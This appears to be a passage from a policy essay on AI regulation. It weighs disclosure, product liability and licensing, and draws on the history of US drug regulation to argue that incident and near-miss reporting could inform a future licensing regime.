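David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that its fixed costs suit large laboratories with a single family of models but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. Amodei again proposes exempting companies that are not near the frontier. But safety advocates have long warned that people can download smaller models and alter them until few safeguards remain. Exempting more small developers would reduce the costs Sacks objects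 to but increase this danger.

Sacks prefers product liability, which makes a company pay for the damage its products cause (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and he has the better argument on catastrophes, because no company can pay for a loss far greater than everything it owns. Liability may be enough for smaller and more frequent harms, and it does not require companies to get permission first.

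### Could disclosure prepare the way for a licence?

The US government could remove most drugs from sale before it could veto new ones. Carpenter and Ezell recount that the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let it inspect drugs already on the market and remove them. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and after 1962 companies also had to prove that new drugs worked. Over those decades, scientists developed better trials and statistics, and crises prompted legislators to act. Vaccines were an exception, with a form of approval dating from 1902.

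On this view, disclosure is useful even to people who want a licence, because it supplies the evidence a licensing authority would need. In the worked example, the choice of rule depended on three things that disclosure would help to estimate. Reports of incidents and near misses would help to estimate how many models are dangerous. Published test results, compared with how models later behave, would help to estimate how often tests miss the danger. Records of complaints, and of what companies did about them, would help to estimate how quickly outsiders respond. Without such evidence, an authority would have to guess where to set its standards, and companies how to meet them.

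A licensing authority could also collect evidence. The case for starting with disclosure is that a mistake in a reporting form is easy to correct, whereas a badly chosen licensing test could block useful models or approve dangerous ones for years.

But drug regulators had decades to learn from accidents that society could recover from. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst AI risks might leave conditions that are hard to escape, which is a reason to adopt stricter rules before the evidence is complete. Near misses are the safest way to learn about such risks because no catastrophe occurs, but SB 53 does not clearly require developers to report them.
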